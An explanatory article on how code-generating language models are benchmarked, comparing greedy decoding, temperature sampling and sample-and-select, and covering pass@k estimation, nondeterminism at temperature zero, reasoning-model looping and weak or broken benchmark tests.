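# Greedy Decoding, Sample-and-Select and Temperature in Measuring Code Models

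## How code models are tested and how they produce an answer

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from a description in ordinary language. To test one, researchers give it a set of programming problems, run the programs it writes, and report the percentage that work. That percentage depends on both the model and how the researchers get a program from it. With greedy decoding, they generate a single answer by always picking the most probable next piece of text. With sample-and-select, they generate many answers with some randomness and submit one of them.

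The two procedures can give quite different scores for the same model. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) tested three of Google's Gemini models on HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 Python problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite solved 75.6% of them with greedy decoding. It solved 92 to 93% when the researchers drew 50 random programs per problem and submitted one whose behaviour agreed with that of most of the others. The gap was smaller for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 93.9% with greedy decoding and 96 to 99% with selection. Selection can also score lower. On MBPP+, another set of Python problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 95.2% with greedy decoding and only 91 to 92% with selection when it ran at its medium or high thinking level (a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers).

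Which score measures Flash Lite's ability, the one where it solves three quarters of these problems or the one where it solves more than nine tenths?

The Flash Lite numbers need some care because Jiang and colleagues ran greedy decoding only once per model and reused that run for every thinking level. They also tested a much cruder rule, submitting the first random sample that was valid Python, and it reached 90.9%. So most of the 17-point gap appeared when they switched from greedy decoding to random samples and discarded the invalid ones. Choosing more carefully among the samples added about two points.

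### The benchmarks

All of these scores come from functional-correctness benchmarks. Each problem has a statement, which goes into the model's prompt, and a set of unit tests, which are normally hidden from the model. A unit test runs the model's program on one input and compares the output with the correct output. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem.

Running the code matters because two programs can look nothing alike and do the same job. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) checked whether BLEU, a score for how much wording a text shares with a reference text, could replace running the code. The scores of the right and wrong programs their model had written overlapped heavily, so resemblance to a reference solution was a poor guide to whether a program worked.

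The same paper introduced HumanEval, from which the benchmark in the opening example is derived. It has 164 problems, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because they had trained their model, OpenAI's Codex, on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which includes solutions to many existing exercises.

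*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, the same summer. The benchmark contains 974 Python tasks that an entry-level programmer should be able to solve, each with three tests. Tests are usually hidden from the model, but the original MBPP prompts included all three.

With so few tests, some wrong programs pass. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give the example of a function that should return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which does not keep the order, yet it passed every HumanEval test for that problem. They built HumanEval+ by generating new inputs automatically and comparing each program's output with that of a trusted solution. HumanEval+ keeps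 the 164 problems but has about 80 times as many tests, or about 764 per problem. GPT-4's greedy score fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+. Liu and colleagues also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions and rewrote those solutions. MBPP+ extends MBPP in the same way, with 378 tasks from a hand-checked subset and roughly 35 times as many tests.

More tests do not help if the model has seen the problems in training. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records each contest's date, so testers can use only problems newer than a model's training data. The collection had 511 problems in its first year, with about 17 tests each, and has grown since. The dates mattered for one DeepSeek model, whose scores dropped sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023,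 just before the model's release.

### From token scores to a program

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step the model takes in everything so far (the prompt and the tokens already generated) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This goes on until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a limit. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

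$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The model itself supplies only the scores. How to pick a token from them is up to whoever runs it, and temperature is the main control. The sampling temperature, $T$, divides every score before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$P_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

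At $T = 1$ these are the model's own probabilities. We can compute the probabilities at any other temperature from them, without the scores, by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. This works because $\exp(z_i/T)$ is $\exp(z_i)$ raised to the power $1/T$.

Suppose a step has three possible tokens, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. At $T = 0.5$ the power is 2, and the squares are 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625. Dividing each square by their sum, 0.345, gives 0.464, 0.355 and 0.181. At $T = 0.25$ the power is 4, and the same steps give 0.575, 0.337 and 0.088.

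| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.464 | 0.355 | 0.181 |
| 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.337 | 0.088 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but never their ranking. When two tokens start with similar probabilities, it separates them slowly. Even at $T = 0.25$, token B is still chosen a third of the time. At $T = 0.8$, the setting that Jiang and colleagues used for their 50 samples, the three probabilities are 0.416, 0.352 and 0.231, close to the original values.

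The last row of the table is greedy decoding. The ratio of B's probability to A's is $(0.35/0.40)^{1/T}$, which approaches zero as $T$ does, so all of the probability moves to the top token even though it led by only five percentage points. Setting $T = 0$ in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software instead treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to pick the highest-scoring token. This involves no randomness, so it produces one program per problem.

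Most sampling set-ups add a second control, nucleus or top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). At each step the software samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold. In the $T = 0.25$ row, a threshold of 0.90 would keep A and B, which together have 0.912, and drop C. A threshold of 0.95, a common choice in code evaluation, would keep all three. Top-p sampling is mainly used to exclude the thousands of very unlikely tokens in a real vocabulary, any one of which could ruin a program.

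Users of recent commercial models do not always have these controls. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation, custom values for temperature and top-p have no effect on that model, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Nobody outside those companies can request a greedy answer from either model. Some models still have a temperature setting, but Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 for all Gemini 3 models, because lower values can cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks. This may partly explain why Flash Lite did so badly with greedy decoding in the opening example, but it can't be the full explanation, because the two larger Gemini models scored above 93% at temperature zero on the same problems.

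### Three ways to get one score

When a model samples its output at random, it can solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. Its single-sample success rate on a problem, $p$, is the probability that one sampled program passes the tests at a stated temperature. (This $p$ is unrelated to the one in "top-p".) Chen and colleagues give three HumanEval problems that show how widely $p$ can vary for one model, a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex. It was 0.9 for adding 1 to every number in a list, 0.17 for adding up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and 0.005, or one success in 200 tries, for decoding a string that a given function had scrambled by rotating its letters in groups of three.

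Pass@1 is the average of $p$ over all the problems in a benchmark. If those three problems were the whole benchmark, Codex's pass@1 would be (0.9 + 0.17 + 0.005) / 3, or about 36%. (For larger $k$, pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ samples passes.)

Researchers can't observe $p$ directly, so they estimate it by drawing several programs for a problem and taking the fraction that pass. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of samples. Ten are enough to tell 0.9 from 0.17, but on the decoding problem, ten samples would contain no correct program about 95% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem.

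A benchmark score is a single number, and there are three ways to get it.

With greedy decoding, the model gives one answer per problem, and the score is the fraction of problems solved. On the three Codex problems, the score could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. This method takes the least compute because the model runs only once per problem.

**The average over samples** is pass@1 as defined above. Jain and colleagues score models on LiveCodeBench this way, with ten samples per problem, a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p threshold of 0.95. The average may be close to the greedy score or far from it. Liu and colleagues measured both for the same models on the original HumanEval, sampling at a temperature of 0.2. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model with 34 billion parameters, scored 71.3% with greedy decoding and 71.6% on average. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, which is the same size and also builds on Meta's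 Code Llama, scored 73.2% with greedy decoding and 61.6% on average.

In sample-and-select, researchers draw several programs per problem, use a rule to pick one, and run the hidden tests on that one alone. In 2021, Chen and colleagues picked the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability out of 100 samples. This raised the score of a further-trained version of Codex from 37.7% with a single sample to 44.5%. Newer rules mostly select by consensus, which means running the programs and picking one that behaves like most of the others. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a rule of this kind to 18 samples per problem on LiveCodeBench. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rose from 40.9% with one answer to 54.4%, while the much stronger GPT-5 nano rose from 88.5% to 91.2%.

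Papers confusingly report all three numbers as "pass@1" because each comes from grading one program at a time. Liu and colleagues mark greedy scores with an asterisk, but Jiang and colleagues put greedy and selected scores side by side in one table under the same label.

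## What a greedy score measures and what it misses

In this example, the three tokens from the temperature table, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, begin three different programs, A, B and C, for the same problem. Program A is wrong, and programs B and C are right. B and C have different code but return the same output on every input. For simplicity, we assume that every later token has a probability of 1, so each program is as probable as its first token.

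| Program | Probability at T = 1 | Tests | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | fails | wrong outputs |
| B | 0.35 | passes | right outputs |
| C | 0.25 | passes | same as B |

Greedy decoding picks token A and writes program A, however often we run it, so it always fails this problem. A random sample at T = 1 is B or C 60% of the time, so p = 0.6. The model gives most of its probability to the right behaviour, but greedy decoding never produces it because that probability is split between two ways of writing the code. (Consensus rules get around this by counting B and C together.)

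People often call the greedy answer the model's "most likely answer", a phrase that can mean three things. The greedy program is the one that greedy decoding produces. The most probable program is the one whose tokens have the highest product of probabilities. The most probable behaviour is the one with the highest probability summed over all the programs that share it. In the table, A is both the greedy program and the most probable program, but B and C share the most probable behaviour.

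The greedy program can also differ from the most probable program. Suppose that token A, with probability 0.40, has two possible endings, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. Greedy decoding takes the likelier ending, so the finished program has a probability of 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. Program B, at 0.35, is the most probable program, but greedy decoding misses it because it chose A as the first token and never goes back. To be sure of finding the most probable program, we would have to compare whole programs, and there are far too many to list.

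### One bit per problem

A greedy run shows only whether the model solved each problem. Suppose a model has two candidate programs for a problem, a wrong one with probability 0.51 and a right one with probability p = 0.49. Greedy decoding fails, just as it does on a problem where p = 0. But if a user can check the result and try again, three random samples will probably solve the first problem and will never solve the second. If p rose from 0.49 to 0.51, the greedy result would change to "solved" despite the small change in p.

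Greedy decoding can hide weakness in the same way. If A is the right program in the running example and B and C are wrong, greedy decoding solves the problem every time, while random samples fail 60% of the time.

On a benchmark with 50 problems of the original kind and 50 of the reversed kind, the greedy score and pass@1 would both be 50%, even though greedy decoding is misleading on every problem. So nearly equal scores, like Phind-CodeLlama's, don't show that a model is consistent on each problem.

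We can write the gap between the two scores exactly. On a problem that greedy decoding solves, the greedy result is 1 − p higher than the sampled average. On a problem that it misses, the greedy result is p lower. With N problems and a greedy score of G,

$$G - \text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{solved}} (1 - p_i) \; - \sum_{\text{missed}} p_i\right)$$

Greedy decoding therefore comes out ahead when its shaky successes outweigh its near misses.

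### Greedy answers against average samples

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for seven models on HumanEval in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*. They ran greedy decoding and drew 128 random samples per problem at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Greedy | Average sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6% | 84.1% | 5.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.7% | 48.2% | 19.5 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 64.6% | 49.3% | 15.3 |
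| Llama-3-8B | 58.5% | 31.8% | 26.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 55.5% | 36.4% | 19.1 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 48.2% | 35.7% | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 25.9% | 11.9 |

Greedy decoding scored higher for all seven models, and the choice of procedure also changed their ranking. Llama-3-8B ranked fourth with greedy decoding and sixth by average score.

A model can solve a problem with greedy decoding and still often fail it when sampled. Even if all of Llama's correct samples had been on the problems it solved greedily, its average p on those problems would be only 31.8/58.5, or 54%. Its sampled answers to those problems were therefore wrong at least 46% of the time on average. For GPT-4-Turbo, the same calculation gives a maximum average p of 94%.

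Part of the gap arises because Song and colleagues sampled with a top-p threshold of 1.0, which excludes nothing. Their samples could therefore include very unlikely tokens, which greedy decoding never picks. If each token in a 200-token program had a 0.2% chance of ruining it, about a third of the samples would fail for that reason alone. A stray token also does more damage in code than in prose. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, six of the seven models lost less than four points when switched from greedy decoding to sampling.

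The paper also reports that a model's best and worst sampled runs on HumanEval differed by 11 to 27.5 points. This range is harder to trust than the averages. With one independent sample per problem, a score on HumanEval's 164 problems can have a standard deviation of at most 3.9 points, but Song and colleagues report 4.9 for Yi-1.5-9B.

Lowering the temperature doesn't always bring a model's sampled score up to its greedy score. In tests by Liu and colleagues, WizardCoder-CodeLlama scored 11.6 points below its greedy score even at T = 0.2.

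Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EVALOOOP*, used a different kind of test and found almost no gap between greedy decoding and sampling. A model writes a program for an MBPP+ problem, and if the program passes, the model describes it and then writes a new program from that description. The cycle repeats until the first failure or for up to ten loops. Across 13 models and five runs, the models lasted an average of 6.38 loops with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. Because one failure ends the cycle, small losses in reliability should add up over the loops, so this near-tie is more informative than one on single answers would be.

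The overall tie doesn't hold for every model. Fang and colleagues also compared greedy decoding with sampling at set temperatures, using a score out of 10 that gives extra weight to long cycles. At a temperature of 0.8, the strongest model, Qwen3-235B, scored 7.69, the same as with greedy decoding. GPT-4o fell from 7.04 to 6.61, CodeQwen1.5-7B from 6.34 to 4.78, and Llama-3.1-8B by more than half, from 2.64 to 1.25.

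Unlikely tokens seem to do less harm in newer models. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared top-p with several other rules for excluding such tokens. Qwen3.8-27B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored between 61 and 64% on LiveCodeBench with every rule at temperatures up to 1. The paper also tested a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, as an agent that repairs real software by issuing commands and editing files. At a temperature of 1, it fixed 46% of the reported bugs both with top-p and with no exclusions. The no-exclusion setting had lowered the scores of Song and colleagues' models by up to 27 points. These results bear on greedy decoding only indirectly, but if unlikely tokens do no damage at a temperature of 1, greedy decoding loses its main advantage.

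On this evidence, greedy decoding scores clearly higher than sampling for small or older models that answer without long reasoning, especially when the samples are drawn at T = 1 from the full token distribution. For strong models, its lead is small or absent.

### Why temperature zero is not always deterministic

On real servers, greedy decoding often gives different programs for the same prompt, though in principle it should always give the same one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports 80 different texts from sending Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

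The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1238, which rounds to 1240. A model computes its logits from very long sums, so the last digits of the logits depend on the order in which the hardware adds the terms.

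That order can change with server traffic. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide the sums across the chip depends on the batch size. The same request can therefore get slightly different logits at a busier moment. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got bit-for-bit identical results, which showed that the chip itself is not the source of the randomness. When the lab switched to routines that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical.

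The fix makes generation slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, it increased the time for one job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about 34% for a version of the fix built into SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny differences change the text only when the top two tokens have similar scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. With the same prompt on a different set-up, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A lead of almost six points had disappeared, and in the running example A leads B by only five. If rounding put B ahead, greedy decoding would solve the problem instead of failing it.

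A change that large is unusual. On the coding problems that Yuan and colleagues used, the top token's probability typically varied by about half a percentage point between set-ups. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the variation is significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. All three tokens in the example fall in the 0.2 to 0.8 range.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects scores by running greedy decoding on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of a model's LiveCodeBench accuracy across the set-ups ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 points. The two reasoning models mostly varied more than the other two, because a long chain of thought has more places where the text can branch. In FP32, a 32-bit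 format with smaller rounding errors, no model's standard deviation exceeded 0.8 points, but FP32 takes about twice the memory and time.

Repeated greedy runs differ a little even when the set-up is fixed. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) ran four models twice with identical settings on 6,596 rephrased GSM8K questions. Between 1.2 and 2.3% of outcomes changed, about equally in both directions, so accuracy did not systematically rise or fall.

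A greedy score can therefore move by a point or two for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. This is far too little to explain the gaps in the HumanEval table or the 17 points between Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's greedy and selected scores, but it matters when researchers compare close scores. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which studies how a prompt's format, persona and urgency affect code, scores each condition with a single greedy run on HumanEval+. Each of the benchmark's 164 problems is worth 0.6 points, so a few near-ties that resolve differently could be mistaken for the effect of a prompt.

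Averaging over samples also reduces this noise. Yuan and colleagues tested one reasoning model on AIME, a maths contest with only 30 problems a year. Across set-ups, its score had a standard deviation of 9.2 points with greedy decoding, 1.7 points when they averaged 16 random samples per problem, and 0.4 points with 64 samples. They recommend reporting the average of several sampled runs with error bars, or using FP32 if a tester can do only one greedy run.

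### Reasoning models and the advice against greedy decoding

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and with greedy decoding they often get stuck repeating themselves. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on 60 AIME problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it repeated any 30-token sequence at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures. In one family that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version looped in 76% of responses and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Models looped more on harder problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest.

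One of Pipis and colleagues' explanations resembles the running example. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training data moves on to the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. Restating the fact is easy to learn, but the correct next step is hard, and the model can't distinguish it from four wrong alternatives. The best the model can do in training is to spread the 70% evenly over all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is then the most probable single move, at 30%, although moving on is still more probable in total. Greedy decoding restates the fact, returns to much the same point and restates it again. Each repetition also makes the next one more probable.

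Random sampling gets out of such loops because it sometimes picks one of the other steps, but it doesn't correct the gaps in what the model learned. The OpenThinker3 models rarely looped at high temperatures, but they still wrote longer responses than the larger model they had learned from. For this reason, Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap.

These experiments used maths problems and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to coding or to the largest models. But on a coding benchmark, a greedy response that loops until it reaches the length limit contains no finished program, so it fails the problem even if p is high.

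Most companies that release reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid looping, according to Pipis and colleagues, who point to the download pages for DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gives the usual range as 0.6 to 1, citing papers from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI. Google recommends 1.0 for Gemini 3 models, the top of that range, and the setting has no effect on some newer models.

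Benchmark builders have to work around limits on the settings that providers allow. In *3DCodeBench*, Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial and open models on writing programs that build 3D objects, with the temperature set to 0.7 wherever the provider allowed it. They also wanted to repeat runs with different random seeds (the numbers that start a random generator), but they ran each Claude model only once because Anthropic's interface rejects a seed when adaptive thinking is on.

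Greedy decoding is therefore a poor baseline for judging sample-and-select on reasoning models. If a model loops under greedy decoding, its score drops. Any sampling would partly reduce the looping, but the selection rule gets credit for the recovery. The same problem appears in the running example, which has no loops. Greedy decoding scores 0 there, while drawing 50 samples at T = 1 and submitting one at random would score 60%. Only a rule's gain over that 60% comes from choosing well, so the fairer baseline is the average success rate of the samples the rule chooses from.

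## Pass@k: success when a perfect judge picks the answer

In the running example, a random sample is right 60% of the time. If we draw three samples, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so at least one is right 93.6% of the time. A perfect judge, who always recognises a right program, therefore scores 93.6%, compared with 60% for picking one of the three at random.

Pass@k is the score of that perfect judge. For a problem with single-sample success rate p, it is the probability that at least one of k samples passes:

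$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average pass@k of its problems. Pass@k assumes oracle selection because the judge is the benchmark's hidden tests, which a programmer with a new problem does not have.

We have to apply the formula to each problem before averaging. These are the results for the three Codex problems from the first section:

| k | Add 1 to a list (p = 0.9) | Sum odd numbers (p = 0.17) | Decode a string (p = 0.005) | Average |
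|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 17% | 0.5% | 35.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 84.5% | 4.9% | 63.1% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 39.4% | 79.8% |

If we put the average p of 0.358 into the formula instead, we get a pass@10 of 98.8%, far above the true 63.1%. Extra samples add little on the list problem, which the model nearly always solves, and they raise the success rate only slowly on the decoding problem.

### Estimating pass@k from a fixed set of samples

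Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from samples. Drawing k programs per problem and checking whether any passes gives a noisy estimate, because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples per problem and counted the number c that passed. They then calculated the fraction of all possible groups of k of those samples that contain at least one pass.

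There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k samples from n, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them use only failed samples. The estimate for the problem is therefore

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If fewer than k samples failed, every group contains a pass and the estimate is 1.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the experiment it averages out to the true pass@k. The k samples in any group are independent, so the chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^k$. The fraction in the formula is the share of groups in which every sample failed, so its expected value is also $(1-p)^k$. The groups overlap, which affects how noisy the estimate is but not its expected value.

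Substituting the observed success rate, c/n, for p in $1-(1-p)^k$ underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose that p = 0.5 and we draw two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. We get no passes a quarter of the time, one pass half of the time and two passes a quarter of the time. This substitution gives estimates of 0%, 75% and 100%, whose weighted average is 62.5%. The unbiased estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, whose weighted average is 75%.

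When there is one pass and one failure, the shortcut gives too low a score. It assumes two draws with replacement, so it allows for drawing the same failed program both times. Chen and colleagues found that some shortfall remains even when n is more than five times k. The shortfall shrinks as n grows, so researchers using the shortcut could raise a model's score just by drawing more samples.

Now suppose that 10 of 200 samples pass. Pass@1 is 10/200, or 5%. For pass@100, we need the chance that a random half of the samples misses all ten passes:

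$$\frac{\binom{190}{100}}{\binom{200}{100}} = \frac{100}{200} \times \frac{99}{199} \times \dots \times \frac{91}{191} \approx 0.0008$$

Pass@100 is therefore about 99.9%, while pass@1 for the same model on the same problem is 5%.

Rare successes are harder to measure. On the decoding problem, with p = 0.005, the true pass@100 is 39.4%, but 200 samples would contain no pass about 37% of the time, giving an estimate of 0. One pass gives an estimate of 50%, and two give 75%. The estimates average out to 39.4%, but no single estimate can be close to it. A pass@100 score is therefore much more reliable for a whole benchmark than for one problem.

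The formula also requires n to be the number of independent attempts. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k: Measuring Reliability and Security of Agentic Code Generation*, warn against using the number of unit tests instead. An agent that makes one attempt and passes 4 of 10 tests would get a "pass@5" of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 tests would get 100%, although both attempts failed. Most of the paper's evidence comes from simulated agents, but in a small real trial, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests on five software problems and fully solved one. The paper's corrected metric, "reliability@k", counts whole attempts, but despite its name it requires only one success in k attempts.

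### Having a correct program and picking it

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the samples is correct, but someone still has to find the correct one to use it. In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a further-trained version of Codex, on HumanEval. Choosing among 100 samples by average log-probability raised its score from 37.7% to 44.5%. Using the hidden tests to choose instead raised it to 77.5%.

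On 22.5% of the problems, none of the 100 programs from Codex-S passed. These are generation failures, which no selection rule could have fixed. On another 33%, at least one program passed, but the log-probability rule chose one that failed. These selection failures were more common than the generation failures.

The 37.7% is probably not the right baseline for the rule. The caption of the chart with these three scores gives a temperature of 0.8 for all samples, but the paper's text says the researchers computed pass@1 for Codex-S with greedy decoding. Another table gives Codex-S a pass@1 of 32.2%, apparently at a temperature of 0.8. Against that baseline, the rule gained about 12 points instead of 7, which fits the average gain of 11.6 points over random choice that the paper reports elsewhere.

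Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the most probable sample, meaning the one with the highest total log-probability. This could do slightly worse than picking at random. One likely reason is that every extra token lowers the total, so the rule favours short programs.

The gap between pass@k and the score achievable in practice depends heavily on what the person choosing can check, and a few example tests can close much of it. APPS is a benchmark of interview and contest problems whose statements include three worked examples. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per problem from the 12-billion-parameter Codex and discarded those that failed the examples. On the introductory problems, a single unfiltered sample solved 4.1%, while one chosen from the remaining programs solved 22.8%. This is close to the 25.0% of problems for which at least one of the 1,000 programs passed the hidden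 tests.

### Why many samples make weak tests worse

So far we've assumed that a program that passes the tests is correct. With weak tests, some wrong programs pass too, and each extra sample is another chance to produce one.

Suppose a model never writes a correct program for some problem, but 1% of its samples pass the tests anyway. Its pass@1 and pass@100 on the problem should both be 0. The measured pass@1 is 1%, a small error, but the measured pass@100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

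Liu and colleagues measured this effect in 2023 by scoring the same models with the original HumanEval tests and with the much larger HumanEval+ set. The stricter tests cut scores by up to 19.3% at k = 1, 24.9% at k = 10 and 28.9% at k = 100, as a share of the original score. Those are the largest drops at each k, and they suggest that the damage always grows with k. The scores of individual models are less uniform:

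| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B, original tests | 32.2% | 56.0% | 81.5% |
| CodeGen-16B, stricter tests | 27.2% | 48.4% | 71.4% |
| CodeLlama-34B, original tests | 52.0% | 82.4% | 95.0% |
| CodeLlama-34B, stricter tests | 43.1% | 73.7% | 89.4% |

CodeGen, the weaker model, lost 5.0 points at k = 1 and 10.1 at k = 100, while CodeLlama's loss shrank from 8.9 points to 5.6. Within 100 samples, a stronger model has usually written a correct program for most problems, so wrong programs that would also have passed no longer affect its score on those problems. The inflation is worst on problems the model can't solve, and weak models have more of those.

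Weak tests are still a problem in current benchmarks. SWE-bench takes real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model edits the project's code, and the tests come from the developers' original change. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 for a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for half of those 500 problems. They had a language model write tests for the code that each fix affects, then write plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, and they added tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing fixes from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

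One of their examples changes how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The password must be text, so the developers' version converts it, but the original tests only tried passwords that were already text. Twenty-five fixes that left out the conversion passed. The request was only to restructure this code, so a reviewer could argue over whether it required handling numeric passwords. Counts of wrong fixes depend on judgements like this and on how thoroughly the researchers check. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies of SWE-bench fixes, which found that 7.8% and 12.75% were wrong despite passing.

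Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks according to a review by AI agents, or 9.4% according to human engineers. Other tasks had tests that reject correct programs for lacking details that were not in the instructions. This lowers pass@1, but repeated sampling partly offsets the effect because a model with enough attempts may produce the required detail by chance.

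### Repeated sampling on harder tasks

HumanEval problems are short, and a model can write 100 answers to each with little compute. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem to test how much repeated sampling helps on harder tasks. They call the share of problems solved by at least one sample "coverage", which for code is the same as pass@k.

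On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved no CodeContests problems even with 10,000 samples.

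Brown and colleagues found that coverage, c, often follows a simple curve:

$$c \approx \exp(a k^b)$$

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and task, and both are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. We can fit the curve to the two SWE-bench Lite results. At k = 1, the formula gives $e^a$ = 0.159, so a is about −1.84. Coverage of 56% at k = 250 then makes b about −0.21. This curve predicts 27% at five samples, compared with a measured 29.6%. It also predicts that 75% coverage would take about 7,000 attempts per issue, though that is far beyond the data, and the paper shows that some models don't follow the curve closely.

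Pass@k rises slowly with k because problems differ in difficulty. On any single problem, the chance of no correct sample shrinks by a constant factor with each new sample. Across a benchmark, the easy problems are soon solved, and further gains come from problems with smaller and smaller p.

Repeated sampling can also save money. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the issues. One attempt with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24.0%, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. But this comparison uses the hidden tests to choose among the five attempts from DeepSeek's model.

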